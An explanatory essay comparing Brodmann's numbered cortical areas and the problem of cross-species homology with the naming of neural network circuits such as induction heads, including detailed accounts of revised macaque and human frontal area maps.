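# Whether brain areas with the same number, or neural network circuits with the same name, are the same thing

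## Brodmann numbers, homology and neural network circuits

Brodmann areas are numbered regions of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann introduced them in the early twentieth century, and in 1909 he published maps of humans, monkeys and other mammals that use many of the same numbers. Neuroscientists still use the numbers, including to apply findings from one species to another. Researchers cannot inject tracers into a living person, but they can trace nerve fibres from area 32 of a monkey and infer that area 32 of the human brain probably has similar connections. This inference assumes that area 32 is the same area in both species, and Brodmann himself warned that areas with the same number were not always the same.

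Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, has arrived at a similar position. Its researchers study the insides of trained neural networks to work out what computations the networks perform. They find small working parts, name them, and then find parts in other networks that seem to deserve the same names. The best-known name is "induction head", for a component that helps a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers have reported induction heads in dozens of models.

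Does "area 32" name the same thing in a monkey and a human, and does "induction head" name the same thing in two models? Both answers depend on what counts as "the same thing", which biologists have debated since before either name existed.

### How anatomists divide the cortex

Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, which differ in the size, shape and packing of their cells. A layer may be thick in one region, thin in the next and hard to make out in a third. The pattern of cells and layers in a region is called its cytoarchitecture. To see it, anatomists cut the tissue into thin slices and apply the Nissl stain, which colours cell bodies. They draw a boundary where the pattern changes along a slice. Nieuwenhuys and Broere (2023), in *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex*, describe this method as the study of local differences in the size, shape and distribution of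 cortical cells. A cortical area, more broadly, is a patch of cortex that differs from its neighbours in structure, connections or function.

Brodmann defined his areas by cytoarchitecture alone. Some later turned out to match functions closely, such as area 17 (the primary visual cortex) and area 4 (the primary motor cortex). But according to *Pioneers of modern brain research*, a history of the laboratory where he worked, area 19 of the visual cortex is not a functionally meaningful unit, and independent research now points to about 200 human areas, compared with Brodmann's 43. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* recounts that other anatomists' twentieth-century maps differed considerably and that no single standard map emerged. A Brodmann number therefore reflects one anatomist's judgement about tissue, even within a single species.

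*A connectional hub in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex*, a study that relates monkey and human brains, reports that the numbers in early atlases agree best in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and least on the lobe's underside. Area 32 lies on the inner face of the hemisphere, in the anterior cingulate cortex, where names are also used inconsistently. In monkeys, the "dorsal anterior cingulate" includes area 32 and parts of area 24. Researchers who scan human brains usually use the phrase for a smaller region that excludes the part where area 32 lies. Someone who matched monkey and human studies by this label would therefore be comparing partly different tissue.

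### Homology and homoplasy

Biologists call the correspondence between parts of different animals homology. The anatomist Richard Owen gave the classic definition in 1843, describing a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form ...". He contrasted it with an analogue, a part that has the same function as a part of another animal, whatever its structure.

Owen's definition does not say what makes two organs the same. In 1870 the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, in *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology*, complained that anatomists imagined an ideal type for a group of animals and called two organs the same if both corresponded to the same part of that type. After Darwin, this was no longer acceptable. Lankester replaced the type with an ancestor, so that organs in two animals correspond if both were inherited from the same organ in a common ancestor.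 He proposed calling this "homogeny", but biologists kept the word "homology" and gave it his meaning.

They did adopt Lankester's other term, homoplasy, which means close resemblance that does not come from a common ancestor. He illustrated it with stone axes. Two peoples with no contact may each devise a similar axe because their needs and materials are similar. If one people then improves its axe over generations, the later versions all descend from its own first pattern, but their likeness to the other people's axes is still homoplasy. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (Thanukos, 2008) lists three ways homoplasy arises in living things: unlike traits can become alike (convergent evolution), traits that were already similar can go through the same changes separately (parallel evolution), or a lineage can regain a trait that its ancestors had lost.

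Whether two structures are homologous depends on what they are being compared as. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because both contain the sequence of humerus, radius, ulna and digits found in flightless ancestors. As wings they are convergent, because the common ancestor of birds and bats could not fly, and the two lineages turned the limb into a wing separately and in different ways. According to Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs*, the entire forearm supports a bird's wing, while a bat's wing is largely a membrane spread over the second to fifth digits, with another stretch of skin running from the fifth digit towards the hind limb.

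Thanukos therefore argues that a claim of homology has to specify which organisms it compares, which aspect of the trait, and sometimes which function. The protein zeta-crystallin shows why function can matter. Llamas and guinea pigs both have it in their eye lenses, and both inherited it from a common ancestor, in which it probably catalysed chemical reactions and had no role in the lens. It became a lens protein independently in each lineage, so it is homologous in the two animals as a molecule but homoplastic in its lens function.

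Whether two structures correspond by descent can also depend on the level of detail. Birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts, but Lankester thought their common ancestor's heart probably had three chambers. If so, the two ventricles taken together correspond by descent, but a bird's right ventricle does not correspond to a mammal's right ventricle.

Homology is especially hard to establish in brains. Faunes, Francisco Botelho and colleagues (2015), in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, point out that biologists kept the same practical tests for homology when they began explaining it by common ancestry instead of shared types. Nobody can inspect the ancestral brain, so anatomists still have to compare structure and development in living animals, and in the nervous system the two often give conflicting answers. Neurons in two species may have similar connections, chemistry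 and function, yet differ in shape or grow from different embryonic cells. Behaviour can also stay similar while the circuits that produce it change.

### Weights, attention heads and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the output on. The network's architecture is the types of layer it has and how they connect. Training sets the weights, which normally start at random values. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it determines the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces a second network with the same architecture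 and training data but different weights. There is no reason to expect the weight at a given place in one network to match the weight at the same place in the other.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the calculation. Every token has a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to it:

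hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector after layer l, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and fₗ is the output of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. A head reads from the vector at one position in the text and writes to the vector at another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this involves two separable operations. One set of weights determines which earlier positions the head draws on, or "attends to", by computing a query at the current position and a key at each available position, and scoring how well they match. Another set determines what information the head takes from those positions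 and how it affects the output.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Induction is the standard small example. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mr" again. A model with an induction circuit will give "Dursley" a higher probability as the next word. (Real models often split the name into several tokens, but it is treated as one here for simplicity.) First, a head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at "Dursley" records that "Mr" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mr" matches positions whose preceding token was "Mr". The head therefore attends to "Dursley" and copies it into the prediction. The circuit needs two layers of attention, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones. It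 also works on random strings of tokens, so it does not rely on the model memorising the name.

Researchers first used the name "induction head" loosely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, acknowledged that earlier work had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms" that tended to occur together, and had given the name to heads in that cluster. They defined the term by behaviour instead, because analysing weights directly becomes much harder in large models. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score. Like Brodmann's scheme, this test assigns the label using a single kind of evidence. Usage has since widened again, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy text, from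 concept-level ones, which copy representations of the meanings of whole words.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the standard statement of the idea that such names should carry over from network to network. In *Zoom In*, an essay about networks that classify images, they proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. A feature here is a property of the input that the network's activity represents, such as a curve at a certain angle.

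They presented universality as a hypothesis. They described their claims as "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for places where fine texture meets coarse, in several image networks of different design. Some low-level features also recurred in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual pictures of objects. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but did not know whether these simple visual features were the rule or the exception.

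They also described what better evidence would look like. Researchers would have to characterise a feature properly, show that this feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many models, and then show that the same structure of weights connects it to its neighbours in each. Finding units in two networks that are active on the same images is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often be active together but are different features.

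If universality holds strongly, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to a world in which every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, and doubted that anyone there would study more than humans and a few domestic animals. Rai and colleagues add that many circuit studies of language models used toy or small models, so the value of those studies for larger models depends on how far the findings transfer. They treat universality as a matter of extent, which seems more useful.

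### Role, mechanism and origin

"Analogous" is a slippery word here. In Owen's vocabulary it meant only that two parts have the same function, yet the test that Olah and colleagues proposed, matching weights as well as matching features, asks for much more. And neither says anything about descent. It helps to separate three claims that a shared name might make:

- **Same role:** two components contribute the same thing to behaviour.
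- **Same mechanism:** they make that contribution by the same steps, at a stated level of detail.
- **Shared origin:** they descend from one earlier component, which means an ancestral area in brains and a common set of weights in networks.

Wings show that body parts can share a role, a mechanism or an origin without sharing all three. A bird's wing and a bat's wing have the same role, flight. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on the level of detail, since both animals flap a modified forelimb with a broad surface, but the surfaces and their supports differ. The two wings have a common origin as limbs but not as wings. A bat's wing and a human arm also have a common origin, but their roles differ. *What is Homology?*, an explainer from the American science-education group NCSE, notes that their bones have the same arrangement because bats and humans have a common ancestor. An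 insect's wing and a bird's wing have the same role but no common origin, either as wings or as limbs.

Eyes are a better example of a shared mechanism without a shared origin. Humans and squid both form images with a lens, an iris and a sheet of light-sensitive cells, and Thanukos notes that their last common ancestor may have had nothing more complex than a few light-sensitive cells. The resemblance is not complete, since light-sensitive cells alternate with pigment cells in squid but not in humans.

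Induction heads can also have the same role but different mechanisms. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available in models whose token vectors include information about position. A head can use the position of the earlier "Mr" to find the token after it, instead of relying on a note that "Mr" came just before that token. A head of either kind could pass the behavioural test of Olsson and colleagues.

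Two networks trained from separate random starts do not descend from a common set of trained weights. If both contain induction heads, the likeness is closer to that between the two peoples' axes than to that between the forelimbs of birds and bats. Lankester explained homoplasy as the result of similar forces acting on similar materials, which fits this case fairly well if the training task is taken as the forces and the architecture as the materials. Despite their separate origins, the heads may match in every detail of role and mechanism that researchers check.

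The three claims also support different predictions. If two heads have the same role, removing either one should damage the same behaviour in its own model, but that wouldn't show which other components each head depends on. Predicting those components requires evidence about mechanism. For area 32, anatomists usually start instead from a similarity in cell layers. From that they have to argue that the monkey and human areas descend from one ancestral area and, separately, that the two areas still have the same function.

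## What Brodmann said his numbers meant

Brodmann gave the number 32 to one area of the human brain and one area of the guenon brain, and he wrote that the two were not homologous, though they lie in similar places, curving round the front of area 24. The guenon is an African monkey from the same family as the macaques that laboratories often study. The passage is in his 1909 monograph, which the neuroscientist Laurence Garey translated into English as *Brodmann's Localisation in the Cerebral Cortex* (Brodmann, 2006). Brodmann reused the number knowingly. He warned twice in the monograph that areas with the same number were often only partly homologous, and for many of them he explained how he thought they corresponded.

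These warnings are easy to miss, because far more people have seen the maps than the book. Garey's complete English translation, the first, was not published until 1994. He writes in his introduction that few people have ever seen a copy of the original and even fewer have read it.

### How he drew and numbered the areas

Brodmann joined Oskar Vogt's laboratory in Berlin in 1901. His task was to map the human cortex in a way that clinicians could use, but he found the human brain too complicated to start with and turned to simpler ones. His guenon map appeared in 1904–05, about two years before his human map. The monograph has maps of nine mammals: the human, guenon, marmoset (a small South American monkey), lemur, flying fox (a large fruit bat), kinkajou (a tree-living relative of the raccoon), rabbit, ground squirrel and hedgehog. What he saw in one species helped him interpret the others.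 The areas around the back of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres joining the two hemispheres, are so faint in humans that he could match them only after seeing them in other animals.

Brodmann believed that all the varied forms of the cortex developed from one basic six-layer pattern, and his chapter *Regional variations in cell structure of the cerebral cortex* describes how that pattern changes from place to place. Often all six layers remain, but the cells become larger or more densely packed, or one layer thickens while its neighbours thin. Elsewhere the number of layers changes. Layer IV, which normally consists of small, densely packed "granule" cells, splits into three sublayers in area 17, the primary visual cortex. In area 4, the primary motor cortex, layer IV disappears, and giant pyramid-shaped cells appear in layer V. Just behind area 4, layer IV returns and the giant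 cells are gone. Brodmann illustrated this abrupt border in a human, a marmoset, a rabbit and a wallaby.

In the introduction to Part II of the monograph, Brodmann wrote that he had generally given homologous areas in different animals the same number, but that "the same symbols do not always indicate absolute homologies". Often, he added, the homologies were only partial or relative. He reminded readers of this in a footnote to his description of the guenon map.

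Brodmann used a single series of numbers for all the animals, so the human map goes up to 52 but shows only 43 areas. Numbers 13 to 16 are areas of the guenon's insula, a part of the cortex deep in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes. Brodmann divided the human insula into a front half without layer IV and a back half with it, but he had great difficulty dividing it further and did not number it. Number 51 is an area near the olfactory lobe that covers much of the hedgehog's cortex. The whole olfactory region is only a small remnant in lemurs, and he could not identify a sure counterpart in monkeys or humans.

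### How he decided that two areas corresponded

Brodmann drew borders between areas by their cell structure, but this was often not his main reason for matching areas across species. He wrote that an area's layers can change so much between species that it hardly resembles its counterpart even in a closely related group. In such cases he relied more on the area's position, and most of all on its neighbours. If the areas on either side were the same in two animals, he thought the area between them was the same too, even if its cells looked quite different. He also accepted that evidence from development might help.

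This method needs a few areas whose identity is not in doubt. Area 17 was the best of them, because its split layer IV is easy to recognise in most mammals, and Brodmann called it a "powerful criterion" for identifying less distinctive areas. Area 18 forms a ring around area 17, and area 19 forms a ring around area 18, so an anatomist who has found area 17 can find the other two. Area 4 was a similar landmark further forward. Identifications should become less reliable with distance from these landmarks, since a mistake about one area carries over to the next. Brodmann's own confidence roughly followed this pattern, as he was surest of the areas close to 4 and 17 and least sure at the front of the frontal lobe, where no area is nearly as distinctive.

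Brodmann used "position" to mean an area's place in the overall arrangement, and he did not trust the folds of the brain as a guide to it. Lemurs and monkeys both have a groove called the intraparietal sulcus in a similar place, but he found that the two grooves run through different areas and concluded that they were not homologous. He considered area 17 in guenons and area 17 in humans absolute homologues, even though it covers a large part of the outer surface of the guenon's hemisphere and lies almost entirely on the inner face in humans.

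Brodmann's meaning of "homologous" is less clear. At the start of Part II, he described homologous areas as those with similar cell structure. In Part III, he followed the anatomist Carl Gegenbaur, for whom homologous organs share an origin, having grown from the same embryonic rudiment. Similar structure does not establish a shared origin, as Brodmann recognised. He wrote that features that stay constant across species show that the species developed in a similar direction, which might be due to descent or to convergence. His method alone could not rule out homoplasy (similarity not inherited from a common ancestor), so a shared number is best read as a judgement that two areas are alike in structure, position and neighbours.

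Gegenbaur also distinguished complete homology, in which an organ had changed in size or shape but kept its internal structure and its relations to surrounding parts, from incomplete homology, in which it had gained or lost parts. Brodmann's "absolute" and "relative" seem to correspond roughly to these two terms. Area 4 was one of his examples of complete homology among primates, despite large differences in size. The rabbit's area 29 was an example of incomplete homology, because it has differentiated into five subareas, each with its own structure.

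### His verdicts on the guenon and human areas

The table sets out the main correspondences that Brodmann gave in his description of the guenon brain.

| Guenon area | Human counterpart | Brodmann's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | The region is indisputably homologous and divides in the same way |
| 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | Complete homology, but 4 is the larger in the guenon and 6 the larger in humans |
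| 5 | 5 | Certain, though the area is relatively much larger in the guenon |
| 7 | 7, 39 and 40 | An undifferentiated precursor of all the human parietal areas except 5 |
| 8 | Unclear | Lies in quite a different place from human area 8 |
| 9 | 9 and 10 | A broad correspondence |
| 12 | 11 | The nearest match, but quite uncertain |
| 17, 18 and 19 | 17, 18 and 19 | Absolute homologues |
| 20, 21 and 22 | The temporal region as a whole | Little doubt about the region, but difficulty in matching single areas |
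| 23 | 23 and 31 | An approximate correspondence |
| 24 and 32 | 24, 25 and 33 | An approximate correspondence; guenon 32 is not homologous to human 32 |
| 27 and 28 | 27 and 28 | Certain in all the animals he studied |

For the visual areas, the numbers work as most users assume. However, Brodmann wrongly believed that area 17 was larger in absolute terms in the guenon than in humans. In a note to the translation, Garey points out that Brodmann's own 1913 measurements contradict this. Area 17 takes up about 12% of the cortex in a macaque and 3% in a human, but it is still larger in humans, at 3,000 square millimetres or more, compared with less than 2,000 in macaques.

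Brodmann decided on comparative grounds that area 7 of the guenon stood for the whole parietal region apart from area 5. He also considered its position, mostly below the intraparietal sulcus, which would suggest human areas 39 and 40. If he was right, a finding about the guenon's area 7 could bear on human areas 7, 39 or 40, but a reader who went by the number would look only at area 7.

The numbers are least helpful at the front of the brain. Area 10 is at the tip of the frontal lobe in humans, but in the guenon it is on the outer part of the lobe's underside, and the tip is area 12. Brodmann called the detailed homologies of these frontal areas "quite unclear". He also found no equivalent in the monkey for human areas 44, 45 and 46, or for areas 41 and 42, which are in the part of the temporal lobe that his contemporaries linked with hearing. Area 44 corresponds to Broca's area, a region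 important for speech. Later anatomists revised several of these conclusions.

Brodmann did not say directly why he didn't match the guenon's area 32 with human area 32, but his descriptions suggest a reason. He described the front half of the human cingulate gyrus, the long fold above the corpus callosum, as lacking layer IV except in area 32. He matched the guenon's areas 24 and 32 with three human areas that lack the layer. By his criteria, the two areas numbered 32 would then differ in a basic feature of their cell structure, which their similar positions did not outweigh. Inferring the connections of human area 32 from those of the monkey's therefore requires evidence besides Brodmann's number.

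### One number for several areas

The marmoset has a single area in place of areas 1, 2 and 3. Brodmann had no doubt that it corresponded to all three together, because it lies between areas 4 and 5, which he could both identify. He called it the common postcentral area and labelled it 1–3. The lemur also has a single area there, which he described as an amalgamation of the guenon's three, but he labelled it just 1. "Area 1" in a lemur is therefore a larger unit than "area 1" in a guenon. The correspondence holds only for the parts taken together, as with the ventricles in Lankester's example of the heart.

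Brodmann tended to describe such combined areas as an earlier stage, from which the separate areas of other primates had developed. This is plausible, but the maps alone cannot show it, because marmosets and lemurs are not ancestors of humans and a lineage can lose a division as well as gain one. He recognised this difficulty in the hedgehog, where one zone takes the place of areas 1 to 3, 5 and 7. He wrote that these areas might be either undifferentiated or regressed.

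Brodmann sometimes numbered an area of the rabbit's brain without deciding what the number meant. He gave the number 12 to a small area at the very front, as he did to similarly placed areas in the marmoset and kinkajou, but wrote that he dared not decide whether the rabbit's area was homologous to the other two. He could not find the area at all in the ground squirrel. He labelled a crescent next to the rabbit's area 17 as area 18, but did not wish to insist that it was the area 18 of higher mammals. He was also unsure which region of the brain the rabbit's area 8 belonged to. But he was certain about the rabbit's area 35, which has an unusual cell structure and lies along a groove that he could find in other species.

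### Why the maps look more certain than the text

Some of Brodmann's contemporaries objected that his maps showed sharp borders where none existed. Brodmann agreed that the maps were inaccurate in places, but said any diagram would be. A flat drawing distorts a curved surface, and it has to show cortex that is hidden inside folds. Neighbouring areas often merge gradually, but a map has to show a border between them. He thought the maps were useful as long as readers treated them only as "aids to orientation".

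In 1908 the British researchers Frederick Mott and Agnes Kelley published a map of the lemur cortex that left "intermediate areas" between the main ones blank, because they thought the transitions were too indistinct to divide. Their map had eight or nine areas, compared with Brodmann's 23. Brodmann agreed that some borders were indistinct, but he thought he had to delimit every area to compare the lemur with other animals. This was reasonable, since large gaps would have made the comparison much harder, but it made doubtful areas look as definite as secure ones.

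His notation made this worse because it showed where areas merged but had no comparable way to mark a doubtful homology. He mixed or overlaid the symbols of merging areas, so a careful reader can see from the rabbit map that areas 4 and 6 are hard to separate. But on the guenon map, areas 17 and 32 both have plain numbers, even though area 17 is an absolute homologue of human area 17 and area 32 is not homologous to human area 32 at all. He did mark one strip on the hedgehog map with an asterisk, because he could not assign it to any of the surrounding regions.

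Some of the maps were also out of date by the time the monograph appeared. Brodmann deliberately reprinted his guenon map of 1904–05 unaltered and listed its faults in the text. It leaves out area 35 and puts area 28 in slightly the wrong place. It also treats the patch at the lower end of the central sulcus, the groove between areas 4 and 3, as a mixture of areas 1 to 3. By 1909 he had decided that this patch was a separate area, equivalent to human area 43, after his colleague Theodor Mauss identified it from its nerve fibres.

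### The missing human area 12

Area 12 was still unsettled when the monograph came out. Kawamura, Miller and colleagues (2011), in *Brodmann area 12*, point out that it is missing from the human map of 1909. It appears only in Brodmann's later human maps, of 1910 and 1914. The discrepancy has some practical importance because researchers now link human area 12 to frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a group of diseases in which the frontal and temporal lobes waste away.

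In 1909, Brodmann used the number 12 only for other animals, and he thought that the guenon's area 12 was closest to human area 11. He also noticed slight differences in cell structure between the parts of human area 11 on the inner face of the hemisphere and on the underside of the frontal lobe. He wrote that one could subdivide the area "with some arbitrariness", but he tentatively kept it as one, partly for clarity. The later human area 12 may have come from such a subdivision, although he did not connect the possible subdivisions with the guenon's area 12 when he described them.

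A researcher who cites the 1909 map for human area 12 is therefore citing an area that is not on it. Brodmann's 1909 comparison also does not show how the guenon's area 12 relates to the human area later given that number. He matched the guenon's area with human area 11 as he then drew it. If he later separated area 12 from that area, the guenon's area could correspond to the new area 12, the remaining area 11, or both.

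## Microscope studies that compared human and monkey areas side by side

Most of the area numbers neuroscientists now use for the front of a macaque's brain come from a map Walker published in 1940, not from Brodmann's monkey map. Walker took most of his numbers from Brodmann's human map but did not compare the cells of the two species in detail. Rapan and colleagues (2023), in *Cytoarchitectonic, receptor distribution and functional connectivity analyses of the macaque frontal lobe*, call Walker's map the most influential one of the monkey's prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the motor areas.

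Walker labelled the tip of the macaque's frontal lobe area 10, as it is in humans, whereas Brodmann had labelled the guenon's tip area 12. Walker also added areas 45 and 46, which Brodmann had not found in monkeys. Each label implied an untested match with a human area. Petrides and Pandya (2009) report in *Distinct Parietal and Temporal Pathways to the Homologues of Broca's Area* that Walker repeatedly wrote that he could not be certain his area 45 corresponded to human area 45, because he had not compared the two. Most later researchers adopted his map with only minor changes, and his doubts were forgotten, much as Brodmann's had been.

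Researchers studying humans and those studying macaques then came to use the same area numbers from different maps. Petrides, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2012), in *The prefrontal cortex*, trace the human usage to Talairach and Tournoux's 1988 atlas, which placed Brodmann's human areas in a standard system of brain coordinates. People who scan human brains have reported their results by Brodmann's numbers ever since, while people who record from macaques or trace their nerve fibres have mostly used Walker's. Both groups could publish findings about "area 46" without anyone having checked that it was the same area.

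Brodmann's and Walker's maps of the monkey brain also differ greatly from each other. *HOA2.0-ComPaRe*, an atlas that matches regions of the human and macaque brains, pairs human areas 44, 45 and 47 with a single region of the macaque's frontal lobe. That region contains areas 8, 9 and 10 in Brodmann's numbering, but areas 12, 45 and 46 in Walker's.

### Bailey and von Bonin's doubts

By the 1940s some scientists doubted that such maps meant much. Lashley and Clark wrote in 1946 that unless anatomists gave clear criteria that others could check, their charts were "little more than the whim of the individual student". Bailey and von Bonin quoted the remark in *The Isocortex of Man* (1951) and partly agreed with it. They had already mapped the macaque and the chimpanzee, hoping to apply the results of experiments on those animals to humans. They came to think that precise homologies would be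 possible only once the same observers had mapped all three species, so they mapped the human cortex too. They used one unusually well-preserved brain, from a healthy young man who had died in an accident. Economo and Koskinas apparently had only three brains for their 1925 map, which was a standard reference, and Brodmann never said exactly what material he used.

Bailey and von Bonin labelled broad types of cortex with letters and refused to divide it as finely as Brodmann had. They wrote that anybody could see the difference between his areas 17 and 18, but that other differences were so slight that a map that marked every area equally boldly was misleading. They found almost no precise borders in the frontal lobe. Layer IV is missing at the back of the lobe and thickens gradually towards the front, where it reaches about 0.3 millimetres. Even between areas 4 and 3, where Brodmann had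 illustrated an abrupt border, they saw a strip that contained both layer IV, which area 4 lacks, and the giant cells of area 4.

If Bailey and von Bonin were right, a numbered frontal area is part of a gradient, and two anatomists could divide that gradient at different points without either being wrong. Their view was probably too pessimistic, since later anatomists have repeatedly found some of the divisions they rejected. But their demand that the same people examine each species was sensible, and the most useful corrections to Walker's numbers came from teams that did this.

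### Area 46

Most of these corrections depend on layer IV. Anatomists call cortex granular if the layer is well developed, agranular if it is missing, and dysgranular if it is present but thin or patchy.

Petrides and Pandya (1999), in *Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, compared the upper outer side of the frontal lobe in humans and macaques, using the same criteria for both. Only a limited part of the macaque cortex that earlier anatomists had labelled area 46 looked like human area 46. The rest looked like a part of the human middle frontal gyrus (a fold along the side of the frontal lobe) that earlier maps had included in area 9. Petrides and Pandya renamed this cortex 9/46 in both species.

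Both the human and monkey maps therefore needed correcting. The old human area 9 combined cortex with and without a well-developed layer IV. The redefined area 9 does not have a well-developed layer IV, while areas 46 and 9/46 do. The old macaque area 46 had a well-developed layer IV throughout, but it combined the counterparts of two human areas.

In a table comparing their macaque map with earlier ones, Rapan and colleagues match area 9/46 roughly to the back part of Walker's area 46. Recordings from neurons there would be most relevant to human cortex that Brodmann numbered 9, but a researcher who relied on Walker's number would look further forward, in human area 46.

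### Areas 44, 45 and 47

Human areas 44 and 45 make up Broca's region, the speech area. Walker did not identify area 44 in the macaque. His area 45 was a narrow strip on the front wall of the lower arm of the arcuate sulcus, a curved groove that separates the macaque's prefrontal cortex from its motor areas.

Petrides and Pandya started from the human areas and looked for the same features in the macaque. Human area 45 has clusters of unusually large neurons in layer III, a well-developed layer IV and medium-sized neurons in layer V. They found this type of cortex in the macaque, but it extended well forward of Walker's strip, onto the outer surface of the lobe. The part of Walker's area 45 that other researchers had linked to eye movements lacked these features and looked more like the back of area 8. They also found a counterpart of human area 44 at the bottom of the groove. It is dysgranular,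 like the human area, and lies directly in front of the face and mouth region of the premotor cortex. An experiment combining anatomy with recordings showed that neurons in the macaque area 44 are involved in controlling the muscles of the face and mouth.

This is strong evidence by Brodmann's own standards, because the macaque areas have both the right cell structure and the right neighbours. Their argument that an area concerned with eye movements clearly could not be the homologue of a language area is weaker, because homologous parts can take on new functions, as zeta-crystallin did in the lenses of llamas and guinea pigs. Macaques have no language, so their area 45 must differ somewhat in function from the human one in any case. The case for moving the eye-movement cortex into area 8 should therefore rest on its cell structure.

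The area that Walker called 12 lies below area 45 in the macaque. It has a well-developed layer IV but lacks the clusters of large neurons. Petrides and Pandya found it comparable to part of human area 47 and renamed it 47/12. The double number helps readers who know only one of the maps, but it doesn't show that the match covers only part of area 47. Walker's area 12 is also unrelated to Brodmann's area 12 in the guenon.

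The table shows how three earlier maps of the macaque brain label the areas on Rapan and colleagues' map. Preuss and Goldman-Rakic published one of the three in 1991.

| Rapan and colleagues | Walker | Preuss and Goldman-Rakic | Petrides and Pandya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back part of 46 | Mostly 46 | Mostly 46 | Mostly 9/46 |
| 44 | Not identified | Part of 45 | 44 |
| 45A (front part of 45) | Parts of 12, 45 and 46 | Parts of 8A and 12 | 45A |
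| 45B (back part of 45) | Part of 45 | Part of 45 | 45B |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 47/12 |

Even within the macaque, "area 45" names different pieces of cortex on different maps. Preuss and Goldman-Rakic's area 45 includes area 44 but leaves out 45A, which makes up most of the cortex that Petrides and Pandya added to Walker's strip. In older experiments, researchers who traced fibres into this part of the frontal lobe reported that the fibres ended in area 8, 12 or 46, or in Walker's area 45. Petrides and Pandya argue that it is hard to tell from those reports which fibres reached the counterparts of Broca's region, and they repeated the tracing with the new borders.

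### Areas 32 and 14

Öngür, Ferry and Price (2003), in *Architectonic subdivision of the human orbital and medial prefrontal cortex*, agreed with Brodmann that his human area 32 does not match monkey area 32, and they identified a human area that does.

Öngür and colleagues treated human brain tissue with five stains and accepted an area only if it stood out with at least two of them and appeared in similar places in different brains. They compared the result with a 1994 macaque map by Carmichael and Price, so Price had worked on both species. They divided human area 32 into 32pl ("prelimbic"), which corresponds to area 32 on Brodmann's monkey map, and 32ac ("anterior cingulate"), which corresponds to area 32 on his human map. The two human areas are some way apart, with 32ac in front of and above the bend at the front of the corpus callosum and 32pl below and behind it. Öngür and colleagues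 think the growth of the frontal pole pushed 32pl there during human evolution.

A researcher who has traced the connections of area 32 in a monkey should therefore use them to predict the connections of human area 32pl. Someone going by the number alone would choose 32ac. Öngür and colleagues found a human counterpart for every area on the macaque map, but some human areas, such as 32ac, may have no counterpart in the macaque.

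Walker assumed that area 46 in monkeys matched area 46 in humans, but the match was only partial. Brodmann made the opposite error when he found no monkey counterpart for human areas 44, 45 and 46. The number 14 has been used for two different monkey areas. Brodmann's area 14 was in the guenon's insula, while the area that Walker and his successors called 14 is along the inner edge of the frontal lobe's underside. Brodmann gave no human area that number. Öngür and colleagues identified a human counterpart of Walker's area 14 and divided it into front and back parts, but this doesn't show whether Brodmann overlooked a human counterpart of his own area 14.

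### "Prefrontal" and "cingulate" in rodents

Neuroscientists now do much of their work on rats and mice, where the disputed labels are mostly words rather than numbers. Laubach, Amarante and colleagues (2018), in *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?*, explain that people who study humans and monkeys usually use "prefrontal" for the granular parts of the frontal lobe and the cortex on its underside. People who study rodents use it for three agranular areas on the inner face of the hemisphere. In primates, researchers often call these areas "anterior cingulate". Laubach and colleagues also surveyed established researchers and found little agreement about which areas make up the rodent prefrontal cortex or what to call them.

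The use of the term "prefrontal cortex" for rodents goes back to Rose and Woolsey, who defined the area by its connections with one nucleus of the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. Rats have cortex with those connections, so by this definition they have a prefrontal cortex. But later work showed that the same nucleus also connects with areas that researchers did not consider prefrontal. Preuss reviewed the evidence and concluded that rodents were probably not useful models of the human dorsolateral frontal lobe, but might be valuable for studying the cingulate and premotor cortex. Several other reviewers defended the comparison by arguing that rodent and primate areas shared functions, whatever their structure.

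That defence no longer requires the areas to share an origin, only to have the same role, which experimenters could test. Neurons in the macaque's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex keep firing while the animal holds a location in memory. Several laboratories looked for such neurons in rats, but none found many. When rat neurons did fire persistently, the animal was holding down a lever or keeping its body still. Damage to the prelimbic area, one of the three rodent areas, impaired performance on some tests of spatial memory, but only temporarily. For spatial memory at least, the rodent areas do not seem to have the role that the name suggests.

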